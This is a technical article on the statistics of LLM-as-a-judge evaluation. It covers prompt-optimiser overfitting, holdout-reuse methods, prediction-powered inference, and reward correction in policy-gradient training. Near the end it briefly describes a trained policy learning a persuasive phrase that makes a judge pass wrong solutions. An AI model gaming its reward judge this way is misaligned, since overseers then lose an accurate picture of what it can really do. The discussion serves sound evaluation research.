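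The label sets are often small. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) compared four models as judges of a drug discovery assistant, using 30 questions that five experts had rated. They chose the best judge and gave it examples of the experts' ratings, which raised its agreement with the experts' majority rating from 0.80 to 0.86. With only 30 questions, luck could explain much of that gain.

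Automatic prompt optimisers try many more prompts than people do. A language model reads some of the current prompt's failures and writes new versions, and the optimiser keeps a version if it scores better on a fixed set of labelled cases. Hu and Tang ran such loops with Qwen models, which wrote four versions a round, and tested the results on 600 held-out cases. With 16 labelled cases for selection, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on those cases than on the held-out ones. With 256 cases, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The tasks were classifying short texts and solving school mathematics problems, but similar gaps seem likely for a judge's prompt, which is also an instruction for assigning labels. With 16 cases, two widely used optimisers also overstated their gains, GEPA by up to 26 points and MIPROv2 by up to 7.

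One reason for the large gaps is that most rewrites do harm. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites truly improved on the current prompt, depending on the setting. The optimiser accepts a harmful rewrite only when the measurement error in its favour is large enough to hide the harm. When it accepts a rewrite that is truly one standard error worse than the current prompt, the measured gain is too high by 1.5 standard errors on average.

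Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* how to estimate the gain that luck alone would produce. They take the case-by-case differences between the chosen prompt and the original, subtract the average difference, flip signs at random, and keep the best of k simulated candidates, repeating this 20,000 times. In one run, an optimiser tried 20 versions of an instruction document on 50 mathematics problems, and the chosen version showed a gain of 6.0 points. The simulation's median gain was 6.2, and the gain on test problems was 0.4. In another run, GEPA made three full comparisons on 100 problems and also gained 6.0 points. This was above the simulation's 95th percentile of 4.9, and most of the gain remained on the test.

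Even a large gain on the selection set can fail to carry over to held-out data. With a different model, an optimiser raised the score on a question-answering task from 0.620 to 0.776 on its selection set, but the held-out score fell by 3.2 points. Most results are less extreme. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the tuning cases and 5.2 on the test cases. Three of the 12 prompts that improved on the tuning cases got worse on the test cases.

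*ESPO* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by resampling. It uses 30 labelled cases to choose among about ten prompts, drawing 20 random samples from the cases with replacement and keeping the prompt that wins on the most samples. This favours prompts whose lead does not depend on one or two cases. But if the 30 cases happen to suit a prompt, most samples drawn from them will suit it too, so resampling cannot replace new labels. Small sets can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompt configurations tied at 16 correct out of 24 and then differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out cases.

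### A judge prompt tuned on 540 labels

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) used many more labels, and its judge still did worse on new cases. The judge rated, from 1 to 5, how faithfully a generated text reported the facts supplied to the model. The researchers rated 540 texts themselves, ran the judge on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, and repeatedly revised its prompt to bring its ratings closer to theirs. They then froze the prompt, rated another 108 texts, and also tried the prompt on other models.

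The measure of agreement was weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of the distance between the two ratings.

| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning texts | Kappa, 108 held-out texts | Same rating, tuning | Same rating, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
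| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

Kochelka and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's drop to overfitting, and the evidence for this is fairly good but not conclusive. If kappa's standard error is about the same as a correlation coefficient's, it is roughly 0.08 for 108 texts and 0.03 for 540, so the drop of 0.205 is a little over two standard errors. The 6.7-point fall in identical ratings has a standard error of 5.3 and could easily be chance. The other judges' results were stable, which suggests that the held-out texts were not simply harder.

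The sampling method may have made the drop larger. To get enough low-rated texts, Kochelka and colleagues used DeepSeek's first ratings to select both samples. Both samples therefore probably included many texts that DeepSeek had rated too low. Revising the prompt could correct those errors among the 540 texts without preventing similar ones among the 108.

The 108 texts are enough to reject DeepSeek, which matched the human annotators' ratings 23 percentage points less often than Kimi did, a gap of more than three standard errors. They are too few to rank the other four judges, whose kappas all lie within 0.044 of one another. Rejecting DeepSeek changed the study's main result, an estimate of how much less faithfully models report facts that contradict what they learned in training. The estimated drop was 0.177 points with DeepSeek's ratings and 0.049 with Kimi's.

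### Editing a rubric without labels

One way to avoid overfitting the labels is to improve the rubric without using them. If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous, and clarifying it might make all the judges more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges on three datasets that already had human ratings. They split each rubric into clauses and had a language model rewrite the ones on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

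On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, the rewriting raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The control edits left it almost unchanged. The rewriting changed the judges' agreement with the experts by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small benefit is possible. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the study's criteria. Three of the five judges came from the same model family as the editor, so other panels might respond differently.

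Han and Kim suggest that when the editor settles an ambiguous clause, it may choose a reading that the human annotators did not share. All the judges then apply the same wrong reading, so their agreement, which is only a proxy, can rise without any gain in the true outcome. Disagreement among judges can still show which clauses need attention, and human annotators can then clarify what each clause should mean with a few labels.

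### Thresholdout

Another approach keeps the labels but limits what a search can learn from them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can freely use one set of labelled cases, the working set, but can access the held-out set only through the algorithm. For a series of candidate judges, it works as follows.

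1. The analyst chooses a threshold, say 4 points, a noise level, and a budget, say ten corrections.
2. For each candidate, the algorithm computes agreement with the experts on the working set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two figures differ by less than the threshold plus a small random amount, the algorithm returns the working-set figure.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added, reduces the budget by one, and draws new noise for the threshold.
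5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose a prompt agrees with the clinicians on 88% of the working set and 86% of the held-out set. The algorithm will probably return 88%, and the analyst learns only that the two figures are close. The next prompt fits quirks of the working set and scores 93% there but 81% on the held-out set. The algorithm returns something near 81%, which uses one correction and leaves nine. The algorithm adds noise, so changing any one held-out label would barely alter the probability of any answer, a property called differential privacy. The analyst therefore cannot gradually work out individual labels, and the held-out set still behaves almost like new data.

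Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data, with 10,000 cases in each of the training and held-out sets and labels that no classifier could predict. Their analyst picked variables that correlated with the labels in both sets and combined them into a classifier. Ordinary reuse of the held-out set gave a reported accuracy of over 63%, when the true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this error, and it still let the analyst find a good classifier when the researchers added 20 variables weakly related to the labels.

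The number of held-out labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. It grows faster with the budget, either in proportion to the budget or roughly with its square root, whichever bound is smaller. However, the constants are very large. With 100 candidates and a budget of one correction, the theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out labels for answers within 10 points of the truth at 95% confidence. The experiment had 10,000 labels, even though it used much less noise than the proof requires.

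The budget also suits prompt optimisers poorly, because they produce many candidates that overfit the working set. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) point out in *The Generic Holdout* that Thresholdout soon becomes unusable in such cases. Their alternative reports only whether a candidate passes or fails on the held-out set. Until the first pass, every answer is "fail", so the analyst produces the same candidates as they would without access to the held-out labels. The ordinary correction for multiple tests therefore applies.

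For example, the hospital might want a judge whose true agreement is above 75%. With 300 held-out labels and a pass mark of 85%, the chance that any of 20 inadequate candidates passes is at most 5%. Keeping the same limit for 1,000 candidates requires raising the pass mark only to 88%. But a good judge may also fail, and the hospital must stop after one or a few passes.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a similar mechanism for machine learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The mechanism stores each team's best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it shows the old score again. With a margin of 2 points, a score can improve at most about 50 times, so even thousands of submissions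 reveal little about the labels.

Another version of the Ladder computes the margin from the data. A new entry must beat the best one so far by more than the standard error of their case-by-case difference. Suppose the hospital has 300 labels, and a new prompt and the current best differ in whether they match the clinician on 30 of them. The standard error of the difference in total matches is about 5.5 cases, so the new prompt would have to match the clinician on at least 18 of those 30 for the Ladder to report an improvement.

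To test the Ladder, Blum and Hardt used random guesses to attack a leaderboard based on 4,000 labels. The attacker submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each case. The vote adds up their small advantages over chance, so the combined entry scores well on the leaderboard but 50% on other cases. On an ordinary leaderboard, which reports every score precisely, the error after k submissions grows in proportion to √(k/n), where n is the number of labels. The Ladder had only a small error under a version of the attack adapted to it. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

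The Ladder's guarantee is also too weak for small label sets. With 300 labels and 100 candidates, even the best margin guarantees only that the reported score is within about 50 points of the truth. The protection weakens further if several teams each run their own Ladder on the same labels. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

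### Why reusing test sets has often done little harm

These bounds cover the worst possible sequence of candidates, but in practice reuse has often done much less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Competitors saw their scores on one part of the test set, and a second part decided the final ranking. Scores on the two parts matched closely, even though some competitions had up to 35,000 submissions. Even among the top entries, any overfitting typically amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy.

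In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used for years. The models scored lower on the new images but ranked in almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If years of selection had produced false gains, the newer models' leads should have shrunk on the new test sets. A slight difference between the old and new images better explains the lower scores.

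Results are more mixed for smaller-scale tuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analysed hyperparameter searches for conventional machine learning models and found no harm from overfitting the validation score in about 60% of them.

Several things protect large benchmarks. One is the size of their test sets. With 10,000 labels, the best of 50 independent candidates would show an excess of only one point. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that competing models also resemble each other, which reduces the number of truly different tries. Blum and Hardt suggest a third explanation, that people who use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand.

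### A few hundred labels and an automatic optimiser

A set of 300 labels lacks the protection that a large test set gives, because the standard error is almost six times as large as with 10,000. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for a test set. Most of the competitions with large gaps between the two scores had small test sets, including one with only 90 public cases, but Roelofs and colleagues attribute those gaps mainly to noise and flawed splits.

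In Hu and Tang's experiments, error specific to each rewrite made up 44% to 60% of the variance of the error in its measured gain. By the square-root rule above, similarity between the rewrites reduces the winner's excess by only a quarter to a third. A simple optimiser has no restraint, because it accepts any improvement, however small, and may write its next prompt in response to the same cases it will be scored on.

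Stricter acceptance rules did not solve this. Hu and Tang tried significance tests and a rule that required choosing a candidate on half the cases and confirming it on the other half. None of these rules produced better final prompts than simply accepting every apparent improvement. One possible reason is that a prompt with a lucky score is already hard to beat on the same cases, so the simple rule becomes stricter as the search goes on.

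With a few hundred labels, the optimiser is likely to exaggerate the gain by a few points, much less than the worst-case bounds allow. An optimiser can still be worth using when the starting prompt is poor and there is a lot of room for improvement. But a three-point lead is weak evidence that one good judge is better than another. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and last prompts on cases not used in the search. With 64 such cases, the estimated gain was right on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points.

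## Using true labels to subtract the proxy's error

A hospital can estimate its overall approval rate without a correct score for every summary. It can measure the judge's average error on labelled cases and subtract it from the judge's average score over all cases. The same idea works in training, where the average to estimate is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights.

### Prediction-powered inference

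Suppose a judge grades 10,000 answers and passes 80% of them. Experts label another 200 random answers from the same source, and the judge grades those too. By the experts' labels, the judge wrongly passes 15% of the 200 answers and wrongly fails 5%, so its pass rate on them is 10 points too high. Subtracting that error from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 70% for the 10,000.

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. With N judged outputs and n labelled ones, the estimate is

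(average judge score over the N outputs) − (average of judge score minus label over the n labelled outputs).

If the judge's long-run pass rate is p and the true rate is θ, the first term is p on average and the second is p − θ, so the difference is θ. This holds however bad the judge is. Because the two samples are independent, their variances add:

variance = Var(judge score) / N + Var(judge score − label) / n.

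In the example, the judge's error is +1 for 15% of answers, −1 for 5% and 0 for the rest. Its mean is 0.10 and its mean square is 0.20, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.16/10,000 + 0.19/200), or 3.1 percentage points. The 200 labels alone would give √(0.21/200), or 3.2 points, so the 10,000 judgements barely reduce the standard error. With a better judge that falsely passes 2% of answers and falsely fails 1%, the estimate is 79% and its standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 2.9 from the labels alone.

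Subtraction removes a constant error exactly, but the more the error varies from case to case, the less precise the estimate. If 20% of answers were false passes and 10% were false fails, the variance of the error would be 0.29 and the standard error would be 3.8 points, so the hospital would do better to ignore the judge.

A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

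estimate = label average + λ × (judge's average over the N outputs − judge's average over the n labelled outputs).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate, and λ = 0 uses the labels alone. If the judge passes 84% of the labelled answers but only 80% of the 10,000, the labelled answers were probably a little easier than the rest, and the formula lowers the estimate by 4λ points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance is lowest when λ = Cov(judge score, label) / [(1 + n/N) Var(judge score)]. For the weaker judge in the example, this gives λ = 0.55 and lowers the standard error from 3.1 to 2.8 points.

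The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between judge scores and labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses it as an effective number of labels:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

200 labels are equivalent to 262 with the weaker judge (ρ² = 0.24) and to about 1,000 with the better one (ρ² = 0.83). Judging more outputs soon adds little, because it cannot multiply the effective number of labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²). The calibrated judges in Lyu and Thompson's study explained at most 8.5% of the variance in the workers' ratings, so even unlimited judging would increase the effective number of labels by only about 9%.

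### Correcting from false-pass and false-fail rates

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, works from two error rates. The false-pass rate a is the share of bad answers that the judge passes, and the false-fail rate b is the share of good answers that it fails. The judge's overall pass rate is then

p = θ(1 − b) + (1 − θ)a,

and solving for the true rate gives

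θ = (p − a) / (1 − a − b).

The weaker judge passed 30 of the 60 bad answers in the labelled set and failed 10 of the 140 good ones, so a = 0.50 and b = 0.07. The estimate is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.43, which is again 70%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the estimates of p, a and b. The table compares the standard errors, in percentage points.

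| Method | 15% false passes, 5% false fails | 2% false passes, 1% false fails |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Prediction-powered | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Error-rate correction | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the error-rate correction is more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. Even with unlimited judged outputs, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise if half the answers are good, and about 93% of the time if 90% are good. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

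Those thresholds apply only to the error-rate correction. Chen and colleagues prove that the prediction-powered estimate has a lower large-sample variance for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also prove that the tuned version has the lowest variance possible when labels and judgements are both pass or fail. In their simulations with 2,000 cases and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, the tuned method's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the untuned method's. When the judges were right 60% of the time, the error-rate correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned method's.

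They also tried the methods on votes for three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using a random 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the older error-rate correction and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned method. Even with the tuned method, the judges probably did not help, since by the textbook formula an interval from the 41 to 49 labels alone would have been about 0.24 to 0.26 wide.

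The error-rate correction does have the advantage of staying unbiased when the share of good answers changes. Suppose the hospital switches to a model with only 50% good answers, and the judge's error rates stay at 0.50 and 0.07. The judge will pass 71.4% of its answers. The error-rate formula correctly gives (0.714 − 0.50) / 0.43, or 50%. The prediction-powered estimate with the old labels subtracts the old 10 points and gives 61.4%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and recommend the error-rate correction for this reason.

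The advantage depends on the error rates staying the same. If the judge passed 60% of a new model's bad answers instead of 50%, a true rate of 70% would be estimated as 77%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger errors when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. With one judge, J was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but applying one set of error rates to both made it look 33 points less accurate (95% interval: 19 to 49).

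With separate labels for each model, the tuned prediction-powered method correctly identified which model was ahead but estimated the lead at about 15 points, and the interval still missed the true value. Shared error rates cannot explain that miss, but it might have come from an unrepresentative set of labelled questions. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the tuned method was within about a point of the true difference, while shared error rates still produced a false lead of 6 to 9 points. Reusing error rates saves labels, but checking whether the rates match requires labelled answers from each model.

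### Labels that also tuned the judge

All these estimates assume that the hospital finalized the judge before using the labels. Suppose instead that it revised the judge's prompt until false passes fell from 15% to 8% of the 200 labelled answers, but the improvement came entirely from fitting those 200. On the other 10,000 answers, the judge still passes 80%, and false passes are still 15% of the total. The correction is now 3 points instead of 10, so the estimate is 77%. The standard error also looks smaller, at 2.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 82%, which misses the true rate of 70%. Arawjo therefore advises tuning the judge on separate labels, and says that tuning includes even informal changes to the prompt after looking at disagreements.

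The same problem arises with a calibrator. When scores have many possible values, the best version of the method replaces each raw score with the expected label for that score, which a calibrator estimates. But isotonic regression has an average error of zero on the labels used to fit it, so a correction computed from those labels is also zero. The individual errors on those labels are also too small, so they understate the standard error.

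Cross-fitting restores the guarantee. The hospital splits the labels into, say, five folds. For each fold, it fits a calibrator on the other four, applies it to all the judged outputs, and subtracts its average error on the held-back labels. It then averages the five estimates. Because each calibrator is fitted without the labels used to correct it, it can be treated as a fixed judge, and the original argument applies. A tuned prompt needs the same treatment, which means repeating the whole prompt search five times and grading the 10,000 answers with all five prompts. Setting some labels aside for tuning usually takes less work.

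### Very few labels

With very few labels, prediction-powered inference can do worse than using the labels alone, a finding Arawjo cites from Eyre and Madras. His software package, evalstats, does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 labels, and he recommends at least 30 for each model or condition.

The poor results have two causes. First, the tuned method is at least as precise as the labels alone when λ has its best value, but in practice λ is estimated from the same few labels, and a bad estimate adds noise. To limit this, evalstats shrinks λ by an amount that depends on how uncertain the estimate is. Second, the variance estimate can fail. A judge that is wrong on 5% of answers has a 46% chance of matching all 15 labels. Its measured error then has zero variance, which makes the interval far too narrow. When this happens, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled cases, one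 false pass and one false fail, which leave the average error at zero but keep its variance above zero.

The error-rate correction does even worse with few labels. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with about 20 labels, it was noticeably biased, while the prediction-powered estimates were close to the truth on average. The bias probably comes from dividing by a J estimated from so few labels.

A small set of labels can still prevent a false conclusion. Arawjo had six language models score 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. Trained raters had scored the four topics about equally (p = 0.47 for a difference). On 120 of the essays, 30 per topic, the models' average agreed with the raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, conventionally considered substantial agreement. But a standard test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002).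 The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06. When Arawjo used the 120 labels to correct the models' scores, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

Higher agreement would not necessarily have helped. In Arawjo's simulations with 1-to-5 ratings, uncorrected scores produced false findings most often when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. When a judge has little random error, even a slight bias towards one group becomes statistically significant.

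In the essay example, the correction was no safer than using the labels alone, since both produced a false finding in 3.7% of 300 random choices of essays to label. However, keeping the judge gives greater power to detect real differences. Arawjo suggests using the correction when ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes the labels about as informative as 1.5 times as many labels used alone, and suggests that a judge with ρ² below 0.2 is too poor to use.

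### Control variates for policy gradients

Training can use the same subtraction. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, multiplies each output's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, then averages these products over a batch. The average is noisy because the batch is a small sample. Subtracting a control variate, a quantity with a known average, can reduce this noise.

The most familiar control variate is a baseline, such as the reward the policy usually gets for a given prompt. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) notes that subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the gradient unbiased. This is because the probabilities of all outputs always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and subtracting the same amount from every output's reward does not change the average gradient.

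A proxy reward can serve as a further control variate. The formula is the tuned one from above, with gradients in place of scores:

gradient = true-reward gradient on the labelled outputs + λ × (proxy gradient on all outputs − proxy gradient on the labelled outputs).

The term in brackets averages zero, so errors in the proxy cannot bias the update. Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, tested this idea on simulated robots, combining a few runs in an accurate environment with many in a crude one that takes less compute. When the two environments differed mildly or moderately and the crude data was not harmful, their method was the only one tested that consistently beat training on the accurate runs alone. It could also work when the crude environment's reward was the negative of the true one, because a reversed reward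 is as informative as a correct one and the best λ is then negative.

This method has to use labelled outputs from the current policy. A run of 1,000 updates with 20 labels each needs 20,000 labels, which is easy in a simulator but infeasible for the hospital's clinicians. Reusing old labels breaks the guarantee, just as tuning a judge on them does, because the policy has already changed in response to those labels.

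Even with fresh labels, a limit remains. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that if each update uses n labels, the variance of any unbiased gradient of this form is at least S/n, where S is the part of the true gradient's variance that the proxy's gradient cannot predict. More proxy scores cannot reduce it. They therefore accept some bias and give the true labels a weight between 0 and 1. If B is the size of the bias in the proxy's gradient, the weight that minimises the mean squared error is

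weight = B² / (B² + S/n).

When the squared bias equals S/n, the weight is one half, and the mean squared error is half that of the best unbiased estimate. When the proxy has no bias, the weight is zero and training uses the proxy alone. In experiments with scarce human labels, the method did better than earlier ways of combining true and proxy labels. The largest experiment used a 3-billion-parameter language model. *DeDPO* (2026) takes a related approach, using a correction from causal inference to train diffusion models on cheap synthetic preferences.

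However, minimising the error of each update is not quite the right goal for a long training run, because random errors partly cancel over many updates but bias does not. The method also estimates B from only a few labels, so it may miss a flaw that rarely appears in them.

### Correcting the reward itself

A cheaper approach is to estimate the judge's error rates once and correct every reward. If a judge gives a reward r of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, its average reward is 1 − b for good answers and a for bad ones. The corrected reward is

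(r − a) / (1 − a − b),

which averages 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, provided that a + b is less than 1. For the weaker judge in the earlier example, a pass becomes 1.17 and a fail becomes −1.17. Neither value is right for any single answer. A good answer passes 93% of the time, and 0.93 × 1.17 − 0.07 × 1.17 = 1.

With constant error rates, this correction has no effect in GRPO, because normalising the advantages cancels any uniform shift or rescaling of the rewards. The judge's errors therefore still harm training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards for that prompt. With 70% good answers, the gap is 2.18 for a perfect judge and 1.07 for the weaker judge. When J is zero, there is no gap and the policy learns nothing useful from the judge.

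A smaller gap makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) proves that training with a noisy judge ends at a lower success rate if β stays the same. Undoing this requires correcting the size of the advantages as well as the rewards. In the example, this means roughly doubling the advantages, and halving β would have much the same effect.

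Rescaling can help when error rates differ between prompts. Suppose J is 0.8 for arithmetic questions and 0.2 for geometry. GRPO then learns too little from geometry relative to arithmetic, and dividing each prompt's advantages by its J could restore the balance. But 200 labels are too few for the hospital to estimate two error rates for every prompt. It would have to group prompts by type, and dividing by a small, poorly estimated J would add a lot of noise.

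El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them in training. Accuracy was up to 6.7 points higher in mathematics and 1.5 points higher in programming than with the same reward models uncorrected. In tests with artificial noise, the corrected runs sometimes did better than runs with perfect rewards. Removing noise cannot explain that, so some of the benefit may come from a side effect such as larger updates. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the noise may have regularised training.

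A similar doubt applies to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026). They used PPO to train agents to operate desktop software, with a model judging success from the final screenshot. They estimated the model's error rates on a separate third of their tasks. The table shows the agents' success rates on three benchmarks.

| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
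|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw reward | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, raw reward | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction helped in every comparison, but the largest gains, 5.4 and 8.5 points, came from separate agents for individual operating systems. For these agents, the correction only shifts and stretches the reward, which Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge makes no difference to policy gradients in expectation but can affect the stability of PPO. The agent trained on all three systems gained only 1.4 to 2.0 points, although the correction should matter most there, because the judge's error rates differed between systems and correcting them changes the systems' relative weight. The larger gains may therefore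 come from a better reward scale, or from chance, since the results have no error bars.

Error rates can also differ between answers to the same prompt, in which case correcting the rewards can change how those answers rank. Suppose a judge passes 60% of long wrong answers but 10% of short wrong ones, and fails 5% of right answers of either length. The table shows the corrected rewards and the calibrated probability that an answer is right, assuming half the answers of each length are right.

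| Judge's verdict | Corrected reward | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer passes | 1.14 | 0.61 |
| Long answer fails | −1.71 | 0.11 |
| Short answer passes | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Short answer fails | −0.12 | 0.05 |

The corrected reward is highest for a long answer that passes, even though the judge is least trustworthy there, but a heavy penalty when a long answer fails balances this. Over many outputs, right answers of both lengths average 1 and wrong ones average 0. The calibrated probability is clearly better for picking the best of a few answers. In training, however, it would teach the policy to write short answers whether or not they were right, because right answers average 0.86 when short and only 0.59 when long. The corrected reward avoids this bias but adds noise, and dividing by the standard deviation of a small group keeps that noise from averaging out exactly.

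Training also changes the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues mention judges that accept wrong solutions containing a persuasive phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step." If the policy learns to use the phrase, false passes become more common, and a correction based on the starting model's answers becomes outdated. Suppose the false-pass rate rises from 20% to 60% while the false-fail rate stays at 5%. The old formula then gives wrong answers an average reward of (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 0.53, about half the average for right answers.

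## Whether a calibration carries over to a new task or model

Suppose the hospital calibrated its judge on summaries from a cardiology ward and now wants to use it in the emergency department, or with a newer language model. A corrected score of 0.8 may no longer mean an 80% chance that a clinician approves. Training a model against the judge would create a more severe shift, but the calibration can fail even without such training.

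### Changes in the mix of cases and changes in what a score means

The calibration carries over if only the distribution of scores changes. The emergency department may have fewer summaries with a score of 0.8, but the calibrator is still correct as long as clinicians approve 80% of them and the approval rate at every other score also stays the same.

A calibration can fail to carry over when one score covers different kinds of cases and their mix changes. Suppose that on the ward, three quarters of the summaries with a score of 0.8 describe short records and the rest describe long ones. Clinicians approve 90% of the short-record summaries and 50% of the long-record ones, which averages 80%. In the emergency department, clinicians would give any particular summary the same verdict, but only a quarter of the summaries with a score of 0.8 describe short records, so the chance of approval at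 that score falls to 60%. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs X changes but the chance of a good outcome for a given input, P(y = 1 | X), stays the same.

Under conditional shift, P(y = 1 | X) changes. For example, emergency clinicians might insist on exact drug doses and reject summaries that the ward would have approved. A new model can cause a similar problem with the same clinicians by making mistakes that the old model never made. This is a conditional shift if X is only the length of the record, but a covariate shift towards texts with no labelled counterpart if X is the full text. In both cases, the old labels contain no information about the new mistakes.

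Under label shift, the third possibility, the share of good outcomes changes, but the distribution of scores among good cases stays the same, as does the distribution among bad cases. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a good outcome then change by the same factor at every score. If 70% of the ward's summaries are good and only 40% of the emergency department's are, the factor is (0.4/0.6) / (0.7/0.3), or 0.29. A corrected score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 on the ward, which fall to 1.14 to 1 in the emergency department, a probability of 53%.

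Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, measured this effect on 9,999 pairs of chatbot replies, in which the first reply won 51% of the time. When they changed the calibration set so that the first reply won only 30% of the time, their calibrated estimate of the win rate was 14 points too low. At 70%, it was 14 points too high. In both cases, the estimate moved most of the way toward the calibration set's win rate. As in Lee and colleagues' simulations, the error-rate correction remained accurate, staying within a point of the truth on average. With no shift, though, the calibrated estimate had a typical error of 0.9 points, against 3.2 for the error-rate correction.

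### Importance weighting

Importance weighting corrects for covariate shift by giving each labelled case the weight

w(x) = (frequency of x in the new setting) / (frequency of x among the labelled cases).

In the hospital example, short-record summaries get a weight of 0.25/0.75, or one third, and long-record summaries get 0.75/0.25, or 3. The weighted approval rate at a score of 0.8 is 0.75 × ⅓ × 0.9 + 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.60, the correct rate for the emergency department. Likewise, the weighted average of any measure of error over the old setting equals its plain average over the new one. Fitting a calibrator to weighted labels therefore has the same target as fitting it to labels from the new setting.

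Weighting the labels unequally makes the calibration less precise. The usual measure of precision here is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². If 150 of 200 labels have a weight of one third and the other 50 have a weight of 3, the effective sample size is 86.

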